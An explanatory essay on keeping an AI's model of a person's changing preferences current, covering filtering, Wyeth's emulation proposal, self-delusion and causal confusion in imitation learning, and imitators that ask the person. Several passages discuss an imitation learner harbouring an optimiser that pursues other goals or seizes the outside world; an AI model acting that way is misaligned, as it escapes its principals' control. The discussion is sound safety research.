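# Keeping an AI's model of a person's preferences up to date with the person

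## What does it mean for a model of a person to stay in sync?

An AI system that answers someone's mail, books her travel or spends her money relies on a model of what she wants. That model is usually built from her past messages, choices and answers to questions. She may then hear news, sleep badly, run short of money or change her mind, and the model won't reflect any of this unless it gets new data. So a model can describe a person well and still be wrong about what she wants this evening. Keeping the model current is a different problem from learning it. Much of the useful theory comes from control engineering and information theory, where people track machines, molecules and noisy signals.

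That theory applies to tracking any system with a hidden state, and a person fits that description. Her mental state is what she believes, feels, remembers and wants at a given moment. Her state today and what she perceives today determine how likely she is to take each possible action and how likely she is to be in each possible state tomorrow. Other people can't see her state, only some of her actions and surroundings. Anything that influenced her but isn't in the observer's data, such as a phone call from her sister, is an unobserved input. Her preferences are part of the hidden state, so they can change without any visible event.

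Several kinds of model could stand in for her. Developers build an imitation model by training a program on records of what she did in various situations, so that it predicts her action from the situation. A world model is an AI's learned model of its surroundings, including her, the weather and the train timetable, which the AI uses to predict what it will observe next. An emulation, or upload, is a program that reproduces one particular person's thinking closely enough to act as she would; the usual thought experiment is a brain scan run as software. Any of these models might use filtering, a procedure that updates a probability estimate of a hidden state step by step as new evidence arrives.

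A model is in sync with a person when its estimate of her mental state matches her current one. Matching her on average, or on the day training ended, isn't enough. Even an emulation can fall out of sync. In his 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the researcher Cole Wyeth, who favours emulations as a route to safe AI, expects that a one-time upload would tend to drift away from the original's state of mind and would have to keep studying her just to know her goals.

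### Ana's trip

Suppose Ana either wants to take a trip or doesn't, and each day there is a 0.1 probability that she changes her mind. These random changes represent all the unobserved influences on her. On day 0 she says clearly that she wants to go, and the model assigns probability 1 to her wanting to. After that, it receives no more information about her.

Let p be the probability that Ana wants to go. She wants to go tomorrow if she wants to today and does not flip, or if she does not want to today and flips back:

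p(tomorrow) = 0.9 × p(today) + 0.1 × (1 − p(today)) = 0.1 + 0.8 × p(today)

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows that the distance between p and 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 0.8 every day. Starting from certainty, this gives

p(t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^t

A model that keeps assuming Ana wants the trip is right with probability 0.90 after one day, 0.76 after three, 0.60 after seven and 0.52 after two weeks. Each day, the gap between this probability and 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 0.8, which is 1 minus twice the flip probability. *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics* (Bechhoefer, 2015) works through the same kind of two-state system, using a protein that folds and unfolds, and obtains the factor as an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. This factor alone determines how fast old knowledge becomes unreliable. If Ana's wish flipped with probability 0.01 a day, the factor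 would be 0.98, and the model would still be right with probability 0.93 after a week.

Every estimate decays towards 0.5, the long-run share of days on which Ana wants to go. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) gives the general rule behind this, which is that an observer without any output data can do no better than the long-run frequencies of the hidden states. A model that has reached 0.5 is still right about how often Ana wants to go, but it has lost all information about whether she wants to go today.

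An emulation that lives a separate life does worse than this, because its own changes of mind add to the person's. If a perfect copy of Ana is made on day 0 and its wish also flips with probability 0.1 a day, independently of hers, the two agree after t days with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64^t. That is 0.82 after one day, 0.63 after three and 0.52 after seven. A majority vote of a thousand such copies would bring the figure after a week back up to 0.60. The calculation assumes that nothing after day 0 affects both Ana and the copy. If the same news reached both, they would often flip together and agree for longer.

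### Three errors that look alike

When an assistant buys Ana a ticket she does not want, the mistake can have three sources, and we can't tell which one from the ticket alone.

The assistant may have a wrong model of how Ana works. If it takes her flip probability to be 0.01 when it is 0.1, then after a silent week it puts the chance that she wants to go at 0.93 instead of 0.60. Longer records can correct this kind of error. In *Universal Filtering via Hidden Markov Modeling*, Moon and Weissman (2017) studied a filter that is not given the law its source follows and has to estimate it from noisy observations. As the data and the number of states in the filter's model grow, its performance approaches that of a filter given the law from the start. The result assumes that the observer knows how noisy the observations are and that the source is stationary, meaning that its law stays fixed. A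 person who becomes quicker to change her mind after an illness or the birth of a child violates the second assumption, so the theorem is encouraging but does not guarantee that longer records will correct a model of a person.

The model may also be right while its estimate of her current state is outdated. For example, the assistant may know that Ana changes her mind one day in ten, but its latest information about her is a week old. More records from last year wouldn't help, because they don't show what she wants today. One assistant might keep assuming that she wants to go, while another lowers the probability to 0.60 over the week. If both have to guess, both guess yes and are right equally often. But only the second has a reason to ask her before buying a non-refundable ticket.

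The remaining possibility is that the model represents Ana's state correctly, but a person or procedure infers the wrong preferences from it. The two-state example can't show this because each state in it is simply a wish, whereas a real mental state includes more. On the evening before she leaves, Ana may be exhausted, dread the airport and look forward to seeing her sister. A model could represent all of that correctly, and a procedure that turns states into preferences could still mistake the dread for a wish to cancel. Longer or more recent records wouldn't help, because the model isn't missing any facts about Ana's state.

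### Letting evidence back in

Suppose now that the model receives one signal a day, perhaps the tone of Ana's messages, and that the signal is right about her wish 80% of the time. Filtering combines such signals with what the model already holds, in two steps that repeat:

Predict: P(state today | evidence to yesterday) = the sum, over her possible states yesterday, of P(state today | state yesterday) × P(state yesterday | evidence to yesterday)

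Update: P(state today | evidence to today) = P(signal today | state today) × P(state today | evidence to yesterday) ÷ Z

The predict step is the calculation that lowered the probability for Ana from 1 to 0.90 overnight. The update step is Bayes' rule. Dividing by Z, the total probability of today's signal, makes the updated probabilities add up to 1.

On day 1 the predicted probability that she wants to go is 0.90, and the signal is "no". If she wants to go, a "no" has probability 0.2, and 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18. If she does not, it has probability 0.8, and 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. The new estimate is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. It is still more likely than not that she wants to go, because one unreliable signal does not outweigh the previous day's high estimate. If the next day brings another "no", the predict step first lowers 0.69 to 0.65, and the update then lowers it to 0.32.

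How much the signal counts depends on the model of Ana, so the errors are not independent. An assistant that uses a flip probability of 0.01 enters day 1 at 0.99, and the same "no" lowers its estimate only to 0.96. It received current evidence but gave it little weight, so its model of her goes out of date anyway. But Bechhoefer points out that the two steps don't require the flip probability to stay constant. An assistant that learns of a strike at the airport can use a higher figure for that day, provided it knows that Ana has heard about the strike too.

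There is a limit to how confident a filter can become. In Bechhoefer's worked case, the state flips with probability 0.2 per step and the signal is wrong 30% of the time, so even a long run of identical signals raises the filter's confidence only to about 0.85. The same calculation for Ana gives 0.96. Each night the chance of a flip lowers the estimate to 0.87, and each morning another matching signal restores it to 0.96. The filter is also slow to register a change. If a single "yes" follows a long run of "no", the filter still gives a probability of 0.63 that she doesn't want the trip, which is sensible if the "yes" was noise and a mistake if she has changed her mind. After a second "yes", it favors her wanting the trip. Waiting for later signals, which is called smoothing, would give a better estimate of what she wanted on the day in question, but an assistant that has to act on Tuesday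 does not have Wednesday's evidence.

### When uncertainty can go to zero

Computational mechanics, a line of research that describes natural processes as machines with internal states, strictly defines being in sync. In *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources*, Travers and Crutchfield (2010) consider an observer who has a correct model of a source and sees its output symbols but not its internal state. Because the model is assumed to be correct, the observer can be wrong only about the state. After every string of symbols, the observer assigns a probability to each possible state. The entropy of those probabilities measures the observer's remaining uncertainty, and is zero only when a single state has probability 1. The observer is synchronised when the entropy goes to zero.

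For some sources, the observer can be certain of the machine's state after finitely many symbols. One example is the Even Process, which emits 0s and 1s, always with an even number of 1s between consecutive 0s. Until the first 0 appears, the observer can't tell whether the machine is in the middle of a pair of 1s. After that, the observer can always work out the state by counting the 1s. Another example alternates between two coins with different biases. No finite record of heads and tails proves which coin comes next, but the observer's uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the record grows. *Asymptotic Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2010) extends the theory to sources of this second sort and shows that the observer's average uncertainty falls exponentially fast, since after L symbols it is at most K × α^L, for some positive K and some α between 0 and 1.

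Two details of this work carry over to people. First, a synchronised observer can still be uncertain about what the source will do next, as someone who knows which coin comes next still does not know how it will land. Second, the observer's predictions become as good as they can be at least as fast as the observer synchronises, and possibly faster. Good forecasts of what a source will do are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the forecaster knows its state.

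The proofs cover unifilar sources, in which the current state and the symbol it emits together determine the next state. Once an observer knows the state of such a source, they can keep track of it by continuing to watch. Travers and Crutchfield also describe a source that isn't unifilar, the SNS Process. In its first state, it emits a 1 whether it stays there or moves to its second state. In the second state, it may emit a 0 and return to the first. An observer who sees a 0 therefore knows that the source is in its first state, but becomes uncertain again after the next 1. Travers and Crutchfield left sources of this kind to later work.

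Ana is a source of this kind. After saying "yes" today, she may or may not still want the trip tomorrow. Whatever probability the model assigns in the evening to her wanting the trip, the chance that she changes her mind overnight brings it to between 0.1 and 0.9 by morning. A signal that is right 80% of the time can't raise 0.9 above about 0.97, so the model never becomes certain. A signal that was always right would make the model certain when it arrived, but its confidence would be back to 0.90 by the next day. *On filtering of Markov chains in strong noise* uses the term "steady state" for the long-run error that remains even with the best possible filter. According to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), an observer of a source with finitely many hidden states will generically pass through infinitely many different belief distributions, and two hidden states can be enough if the source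 isn't unifilar. The model therefore can't reduce Ana's history to a short list of cases and has to keep track of the probability itself.

A real person is surely further from unifilarity than Ana is, since much of what changes a person's mind doesn't show in the next thing they do. An assistant's remaining uncertainty therefore has to be small enough for the action it is about to take, not zero. For example, 0.90 might be good enough for suggesting a hotel but not for paying for one.

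The question took its present form in 2025, in the comments on a post in which Wyeth proposed learning an emulation of a person by imitating her. A commenter objected that such a model is hard to keep in sync with the person's current mental state, and suggested instead letting the AI build a world model that includes people, then extracting the current person from it.

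## Why can a model trained to imitate a person lose track of her?

Suppose Ana has an emulation that thinks faster than she does. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. He thinks some people's emulations, though not everyone's, could come close to acting purely as the original's agent. So a system can in principle be smarter than a person and still share her goals almost perfectly. Wyeth hypothesizes that emulation is essentially the only way to achieve this.

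### Wyeth's plan

The weak form of the hypothesis is that it is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent that wants what Ana wants without an emulation of her at its core. The strong form is that it is impossible. Wyeth finds the strong form reasonably plausible because an AI working for Ana across a huge range of tasks must predict her wishes in cases that neither of them has met before. He suspects that a person's values are about as complex as her mind, so working them out exactly more or less requires running the mind. Values also tend to refer to their owner. For example, Wyeth wants to go on solving maths problems himself for ten thousand years, and he would not be satisfied if something else solved them.

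One commenter objected that any powerful program dealing with a person would come to model her accurately, whether or not it shared her goals. Wyeth answered that his claim is about making a model of someone a core part of how the program decides, which is different from just having a model of her.

Nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail to emulate it, so Wyeth proposes to learn the emulation by training an imitation model on records of what Ana does. He concedes that a pointer to Ana, some way of telling an AI "do what this person wants", would probably be much simpler than a model of her. But he finds a pointer very difficult to construct, whereas he can see how to build a model by imitation.

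But the learner's job is harder than Ana's, because she only has to act, while the learner has to estimate how likely each of her possible actions is. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such a learner to an alien actress who has to be smarter than the person she plays. Wyeth accepts this and the related worry that training might produce a capable optimiser inside the learner that does not behave like Ana in new situations. He would make prediction easier by adding data from her brain and body, and would train a new network from scratch. He doubts that fine-tuning a large existing language model would produce an emulation that behaves properly in new situations, and thinks prompting one is even less likely to work. *Guardian Angels*, an essay from mid-2026, presents a more hopeful view of existing language models and proposes personalising them "in the spirit of uploading" so that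 they emulate the user's values.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a short argument that imitation is safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well. Most of the paper responds to stories about how this could go wrong. In one, predicting people well requires a subroutine that decides what to think about, and the subroutine seizes the outside world to make its predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine's choices have only ever had effects inside the computation, so a simple model in which they have no other effects fits all of its experience. The subroutine would therefore have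 no reason to take a more complicated model seriously.

Wyeth suspects that imitation with massive neural networks is not safe by default. A network can score well in training and still end up pursuing something other than imitation, and he thinks researchers would have to solve several problems like this before it was safe. He claims only that some safe imitation algorithm should exist. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right about large networks too, their conclusion is about extinction, and a program that behaves just like a human could still be wrong about what Ana wants today.

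### The real person keeps changing

The commenter who replied to Wyeth raised this second problem. News, weather and phone calls change Ana's state all day. A model of her receives only what its developers give it, so it misses most of these changes unless she wears sensors at all times. The training data have the same gap. Developers can collect her actions under different circumstances, but her brain state also differs from one record to the next, and presumably they can't observe it. The commenter was unsure how much more data would make up for this. The difficulty would be minor with perfect uploading technology, the commenter thought, but it seemed significant in the early stages of pure imitation learning.

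Wyeth did not dispute the point. He mostly addressed the commenter's alternative, extracting the person from a world model, which he considers technically harder than imitation. He allowed that an imitation-learned agent might at some point have to learn by interacting with the person it imitates over longer periods.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe the same mismatch in robotics in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. They write the human's policy as a function of her own observations, summarised in whatever way she finds useful for the task, and the robot's policy as a function of its own observations, summarised in its own way. Copying her actions therefore assumes that her summary can be recovered from the robot's. This can fail because the robot's sensors missed something she saw, or because the robot's summary left it out. After reviewing over 100 papers, they call it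 unreasonable to expect the two summaries to match naturally in real-world settings.

Wyeth later added a caveat of his own at the top of his post. The biggest obstacle to getting the plan right, he wrote, is making sure that the features given to the model entirely screen off the world outside the person. In symbols, the requirement is roughly

P(her action | features, rest of the world) = P(her action | features)

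Once the model has the features, nothing else should help it predict what she does. Wyeth thinks meeting this condition will require a very carefully constructed learning environment, and he isn't sure how difficult that is in practice.

If the developers put Ana in a quiet room with a single screen and recorded everything it showed, they would capture most of what reaches her during the session, but not what happened earlier that day. If her sister called at breakfast with bad news, the call affects her answers but doesn't appear in the model's features. The model also eventually has to act for her outside the room.

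### A storm alert the model never sees

Suppose Ana has a ferry booked every day, and she cancels whenever she sees a storm alert on her phone, but never otherwise. Each day has a 30% chance of an alert, independent of other days. The model's records contain every booking and cancellation but no alerts.

The best the model can learn is that Ana cancels with probability 0.3. This estimate is calibrated, since she cancels on 30% of the days to which the model assigns it. But 0.3 is never the right probability for someone who knows whether there is an alert that day, because Ana always cancels when there is one and never cancels otherwise.

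If the model acts for Ana by sampling from its prediction, it does what she would have done with probability

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

If the model always picks the more likely action, it never cancels, so it matches Ana on 70% of days but leaves her with a ticket on every stormy day. A model that samples its actions instead looks more like Ana over a year because it cancels as often as she does, but it agrees with her on fewer days.

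More records of the same kind reduce the standard error of the 0.3 estimate, from about 0.046 after 100 days to about 0.005 after 10,000 days, but the agreement stays at 58%. The commenter asked how much extra data would compensate, and one answer is that no amount does for an input like this one.

Wyeth calls understanding how neural networks generalise the main bottleneck of his plan. Another commenter replied that generalisation to unfamiliar situations is a notorious problem on which there has been little progress, while Wyeth thinks it is tractable. The storm alert causes trouble whichever of them is right, because the model acts on days just like those in its records and has learned everything the records contain.

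Missing inputs can also make the model learn about things other than the person. Suppose ferry prices usually fall before a storm, and the records include prices but not the weather. A model trained for accuracy will then use prices to predict storms, and storms to predict what Ana will do. Its predictions improve, but part of what it has learned is about the weather and the ferry company. If the company holds a sale in fine weather, the model will cancel her trip. This is presumably why Wyeth's caveat also includes the condition that the model should not need to predict the external world.

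### Treating its own action as evidence

So far the model has only been ignorant of the alert. Once it starts acting for Ana, it can become confident and wrong.

Say that on Tuesday the model samples "cancel", and the cancellation goes into the same log as all of Ana's own. The model then has to decide whether to warn her sister about the weather. In the training records, every cancellation followed an alert. Bayes' rule gives

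P(alert | Ana cancels) = 1 × 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1

If the model applies this to its own cancellation, it assigns probability 1 to an alert, and the sister gets a storm warning. But the cancellation came from a random draw unrelated to the weather, so the chance of an alert is still 0.3. If the draw had come out as "go", the model would have assigned probability 0 to an alert, and the chance would still have been 0.3.

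Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. They explain it by the difference between observing an action and setting it. When Ana cancels, an observer learns something about whatever made her cancel. When the model sets the action itself, without knowing about the alert, the action carries no information about the alert. Causal inference marks an action of the second sort as do(a). For a hidden cause θ, an action a and an observed result o, the two ways of updating are

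After observing the action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

After setting the action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the person would have taken this action given the hidden cause. The calculation must include this factor only when she took the action, not when the model did. The model can still learn from the results of its own action. If it cancels and Ana writes back, annoyed, that the sky is blue, her reply is evidence about the alert.

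In a small example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on her choices, but not told where the prize is, picks each box half the time. After picking a box, it should predict a prize with probability one half, but it predicts one with certainty because the chosen box always held the prize in its training data.

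In a longer example, Ortega and colleagues built a model of an expert playing a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and plays it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with 0.1. The model imitated her for 20 rounds without being told which arm was best. In three runs it treated its own past choices as if they were the expert's, and in two of these it settled on a wrong arm. In three further runs it treated them as set actions, tried more arms early on, and was mostly playing the best arm by the end of each run. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain why the model can stay on a wrong arm. If the model counts its choice as the expert's, playing an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best one, against any other arm, by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. A failure to pay multiplies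 the same odds by 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one third, so playing a bad arm and losing doubles the model's odds that the arm is the best one.

Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, where the hidden cause can be the writer's intention or emotional state. An assistant that drafts messages in Ana's name faces this problem whenever it rereads the thread. If it wrote a cheerful reply because cheerful replies are common in her mailbox, the reply is not evidence that she was cheerful. The problem gets worse if developers retrain the assistant on the mailbox without separating its messages from hers. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on its own output only confirms its biases.

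The correction is easy to write down but harder to train. To apply it, a system needs to know which entries are its own and which hidden causes lie behind the person's actions. Ortega and colleagues show that it can learn the right behaviour if, during training, it acts and the expert then reveals what she would have done at that point. Recorded demonstrations alone are generally not enough, even if they contain every possible sequence of actions and results. When the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the record no longer applies, and switching to a different record may bring in a different hidden cause. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem and said that solving it would require assumptions about the hidden causes.

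They also say the problem becomes small if the observations reveal the hidden cause well enough, because it then hardly matters how the model treats its own actions. A model that received the storm alerts would not need to infer them from cancellations.

### More inputs can make imitation worse

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed that recording more inputs can make an imitating model worse. In their example, a network learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road, the light stays off until somebody brakes, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard masked out, an identical network learns to brake in response to the road ahead.

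Ana's mailbox could mislead a model in the same way. Suppose a refund notice arrives within a minute of every cancellation, and each day's record lists her emails next to her decision. A model can then predict her cancellations perfectly from the refund notices. But when it has to decide for her, nobody has cancelled yet, so no refund notice has arrived and the model never cancels. Its agreement with her drops from 100% on the old records to 70% of days.

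To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical networks on the same demonstrations of simulated control tasks and Atari games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. Both networks predicted held-out expert actions almost without error. As the number of demonstrations grew, the ordinary networks approached the expert's score in play. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same level, or never reached it. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better than the ordinary network but played worse.

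They also reproduce results that Wang and colleagues obtained with two versions of a driving model in a realistic video game. Only one version received the car's recent path as an input.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

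The spreads for interventions and collisions are wide, so the exact ratios don't mean much. But the version that predicted the demonstrations better drove about half as far. This makes a common test for models of people unreliable. Developers who check an imitation of Ana by how well it predicts her held-out messages could choose the version that does worse when it acts for her.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs influence the expert. They train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs switched off, so each choice of inputs gives a candidate policy. Then they either ask the expert what she would do in situations where the candidates would act differently, or let the candidates act and compare their rewards. In the driving example, somebody would switch the brake light on and off and see that the driver ignores it.

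Later work looked for less demanding remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the case where the misleading input is the person's own previous action, and proposes a method that works from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues avoid having to question an expert. They start the system from chosen initial states and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the model. Under their assumptions, the method never hides an input that truly influences the expert, and they demonstrate it on a balancing pole and a simulated robot arm. The method seems hard to apply to a person, because a researcher can't put Ana in a chosen mood and restart her day from there.

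### What a longer history can recover

An input that the model never receives may still leave traces over time, and whether history helps depends on how long those traces last.

Suppose Ana's sister is ill all month, and Ana therefore cancels outings 80% of the time instead of 30%. The model isn't told about the illness and initially gives it a probability of 0.5. Over ten days, Ana cancels eight outings and keeps two. The odds in favour of illness are then (0.8 ÷ 0.3)^8 × (0.2 ÷ 0.7)^2, or about 209 to 1, and the model can predict her nearly as well as someone who knows about the illness. Ten days of history don't help the model predict the storm alerts, because each morning's alert is independent of the earlier ones. The probability of an alert on day 11 is still 0.3.

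Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied the favourable case, where the expert knows a hidden context that stays fixed for a whole episode, such as which arm of a slot machine is the right one. The imitator sees only the history of actions and results. They compared off-policy methods, which learn only from recordings of the expert, with on-policy methods, which also let the learner act during training so that it learns from situations its own mistakes have produced.

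They ran both learners on a machine with five arms for 2,000 steps, varying the error rates of the expert and the feedback, with 100 trials for each combination. After each pull, the learner received noisy feedback on whether the arm was right. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The off-policy learner matched her in some settings and failed badly in others, and a small change in either error rate could make it fail. Where it failed, it pulled an arm at random on the first step and kept repeating it despite 2,000 rounds of feedback, which is right one time in five. Researchers call this latching. Swamy and colleagues trace it to the factor P(a | θ) that Ortega and colleagues had identified, which makes the off-policy learner treat its own first guess as the choice of someone who knew the right arm.

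In their results, off-policy learning worked over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. If an expert is nearly always right, a learner that mistakes its own choices for hers treats each one as almost certainly right. If she makes more mistakes, the learner has less reason to be confident, and the feedback has a chance to correct it. Recordings of a very consistent person might therefore make her easier to predict but more dangerous to imitate.

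The guarantees for on-policy learning hold only if the history eventually reveals the context and the learner can recover from its early mistakes, as it can after pulling a wrong arm but not after cancelling a non-refundable trip. The guarantees also describe average performance over a long run, and Ana's circumstances may change well before the run is long enough. Swamy and colleagues argue that interaction is necessary as well as sufficient to prevent latching, so they doubt that methods that learn from recordings alone, including the copycat work, would reliably carry over from simulations to real problems.

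Much of a person's mental state probably changes faster than the month-long illness but more slowly than the daily alert. Storms also tend to come in spells. Suppose an alert today means a 65% chance of another tomorrow, and no alert today means a 15% chance of one tomorrow, so that alerts still occur on 30% of days overall. If the model sees each day what Ana herself decided, it can infer yesterday's alert from yesterday's decision. A model that samples its action then agrees with her on 68.5% of days instead of 58%.

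Then the model takes over the decisions and treats its own entries in the log as hers. After a day on which it cancelled, it cancels again with probability 0.65. Its cancellations come in spells of the same average length as Ana's and make up 30% of days, so a year of its log would look like a year of hers. But the spells have no connection with the actual weather, so in effect the model is simulating a different Ana, who has different weather. Agreement drops back to 58%, and the model is no longer calibrated, since on days when it estimates a 65% chance of an alert, the actual chance is 30%.

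The theory has started to cover hidden influences that change. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) lets the hidden variable vary within an episode and treats the fixed context of Swamy and colleagues as a special case, from which their theoretical results follow. It also allows for hidden influences that the expert doesn't observe either, which seems right for people, since Ana may not notice that a bad night is making her cautious. The paper gives bounds on how far an imitator falls short of the expert, but these don't help the imitator recover an influence that leaves no trace in the data. Swamy and colleagues had already pointed to earlier work on this case, in which the context keeps changing and each value shows up in only one step, so history can't improve the estimate. A new job or a long illness affects many of Ana's decisions,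 and an imitator could detect it after seeing enough of them. A phone call at breakfast may affect only one decision, and the log would show its effect too late to help predict that decision.

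## Can the model keep up by continuing to observe and question the person?

The simplest way to keep a model of a person up to date is to keep learning from them. Wyeth thinks even an emulation of the person would need to do this. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he suspects that under most conditions an emulation's goals eventually stop closely matching the original person's, so that an emulation that started out acting purely for that person would end up caring about them only a little, or perhaps not at all.

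A copy that runs faster than the person drifts away from them sooner. A commenter told Wyeth that his own values had changed over ten years, so a copy running much faster than him would soon diverge. In the example of Ana's trip, a copy that runs at her speed and changes its mind independently still agrees with her after one day with probability 0.82. If the copy runs ten times as fast, it has ten chances to change its mind for each one of hers, and the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^11, or 0.54. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, and that adult minds are fairly stable. He may be right about values, but a copy with all of Ana's values could still be wrong about whether she wants to travel on Friday.

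Wyeth wants to train a program that acts on its best guess about Ana's interests while continuing to improve it. He describes the program as "a partial upload that wants to be completed". This leaves open when the program should act and when it should ask.

### Acting when the hypotheses agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives an exact rule for this. Earlier theory assumed that a learner practises in episodes that restart, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Much of what an assistant does can't be restarted. In the paper's example, a possible client won't forget a sales rep's bad first email. The paper's imitator therefore learns while it acts, in one continuous history, and its training never formally ends.

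The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the person behaves. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every action after every possible history, and each has a prior weight. At every step the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the person chose herself.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
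3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it lets the person decide.

In symbols, with q for the probability of asking:

P(imitator takes action a) = min over kept hypotheses π of π(a | history)

q = 1 − the sum of these minimums over all actions

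Suppose the imitator answers dinner invitations for Ana and gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses, that she accepts with probability 0.7 and that she accepts with probability 0.5. It takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities the hypotheses assign to it, so it accepts half of the invitations, declines 30% and passes the remaining 20% to Ana. If she really accepts 70% of the time and α is 0.01, it takes about 56 of her own decisions to push the wrong hypothesis below the threshold. She sees one invitation in five, so this takes about 280 invitations. After that, the imitator accepts with probability 0.7 and no longer asks her.

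The imitator's own actions never change the weights, so it avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about the person.

Cohen and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request she decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and her probability of choosing each feature for a given client is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives about half a million hypotheses about how she chooses. A client quits once the recommendations are clearly inconsistent with the client's tastes, defined as a likelihood ratio above 100. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients make requests on three steps out of eight, so the agent handled about 4% of the requests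 herself.

The simulation is favourable to the imitator, since the agent's tastes never change and the true hypothesis is on the list.

### How often it has to ask

Cohen and colleagues also prove a limit on the questions:

E[ sum over all steps of q³ ] ≤ |A| × α^(−3) × (24 ÷ w + 12)

Here |A| is the number of available actions and w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over infinitely many steps, the expected total is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. The total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if the imitator asked on day t with probability 1 ÷ √t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but it would ask about 199 questions in the first 10,000 days and never stop asking.

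The cube arises because the imitator has to ask in order to learn. A standard argument limits the squared disagreement among the hypotheses on the steps where the imitator sees the person act. It sees her act only with probability q, which adds a third factor of q.

If all the hypotheses in the restaurant simulation start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum is about 2 × 10^50. Each cube is at most 1, so the sum over 32,768 steps couldn't exceed 32,768 anyway. The theorem shows that questions eventually become rare, but it gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. The 487 questions in the simulation are much better evidence that the method can be practical. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest starting with a period in which the person makes every decision, which would usually raise the weight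 of the true hypothesis before the imitator takes over.

A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, so it questions the person for longer. The probability that the true hypothesis is never discarded is at least 1 − α ÷ w. In the simulation α was 10^(−14), so the chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis was below one in 100 million. As long as that hypothesis is kept, the imitator's probabilities converge to the person's. But developers need an estimate of w to choose α sensibly, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on this. They also concede that in many settings no hypothesis on the list will match the person exactly.

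### Sharing a history with the person

The theory defines the person's policy and the imitator's policy on the same history of actions and observations, but the imitator never sees most of Ana's own history.

In the earlier example, storm alerts make Ana cancel her ferry on 30% of days, and the imitator never sees the alerts. Suppose a storm follows every alert and never comes without one. Once the kept hypotheses all give a probability of 0.3 that she cancels, no probability is left over for asking her. The imitator then cancels at random on 30% of days without consulting her, although she could have told it each morning whether there was an alert.

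Ana never takes the ferry in a storm, but the imitator has her do so with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or on 21% of days. Another theorem in the paper says roughly that events which would be extremely unlikely with the person acting stay unlikely with the imitator acting. It doesn't apply here because it requires fairness, which means that the consequences of an action don't depend on who chose it. The sea is always calm when Ana keeps her ticket, but there is a storm 30% of the time when the imitator keeps it. Cohen and colleagues introduce fairness mainly to exclude surroundings that react to the imitator's internals, but an unobserved input also violates it. The limit on questions and the convergence result hold without fairness, so the imitator still becomes confident, and only the guarantee against disasters is lost.

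Ana's changes of mind cause similar trouble. The theory doesn't require her to be stationary, so a hypothesis can include the 0.1 probability that she changes her mind about the trip overnight. After a silent week, every good hypothesis gives the probability that she wants to go as 0.60. The imitator is uncertain what she wants today, but the rule makes it ask only when the good hypotheses differ. It therefore books the trip with probability 0.60, without asking her.

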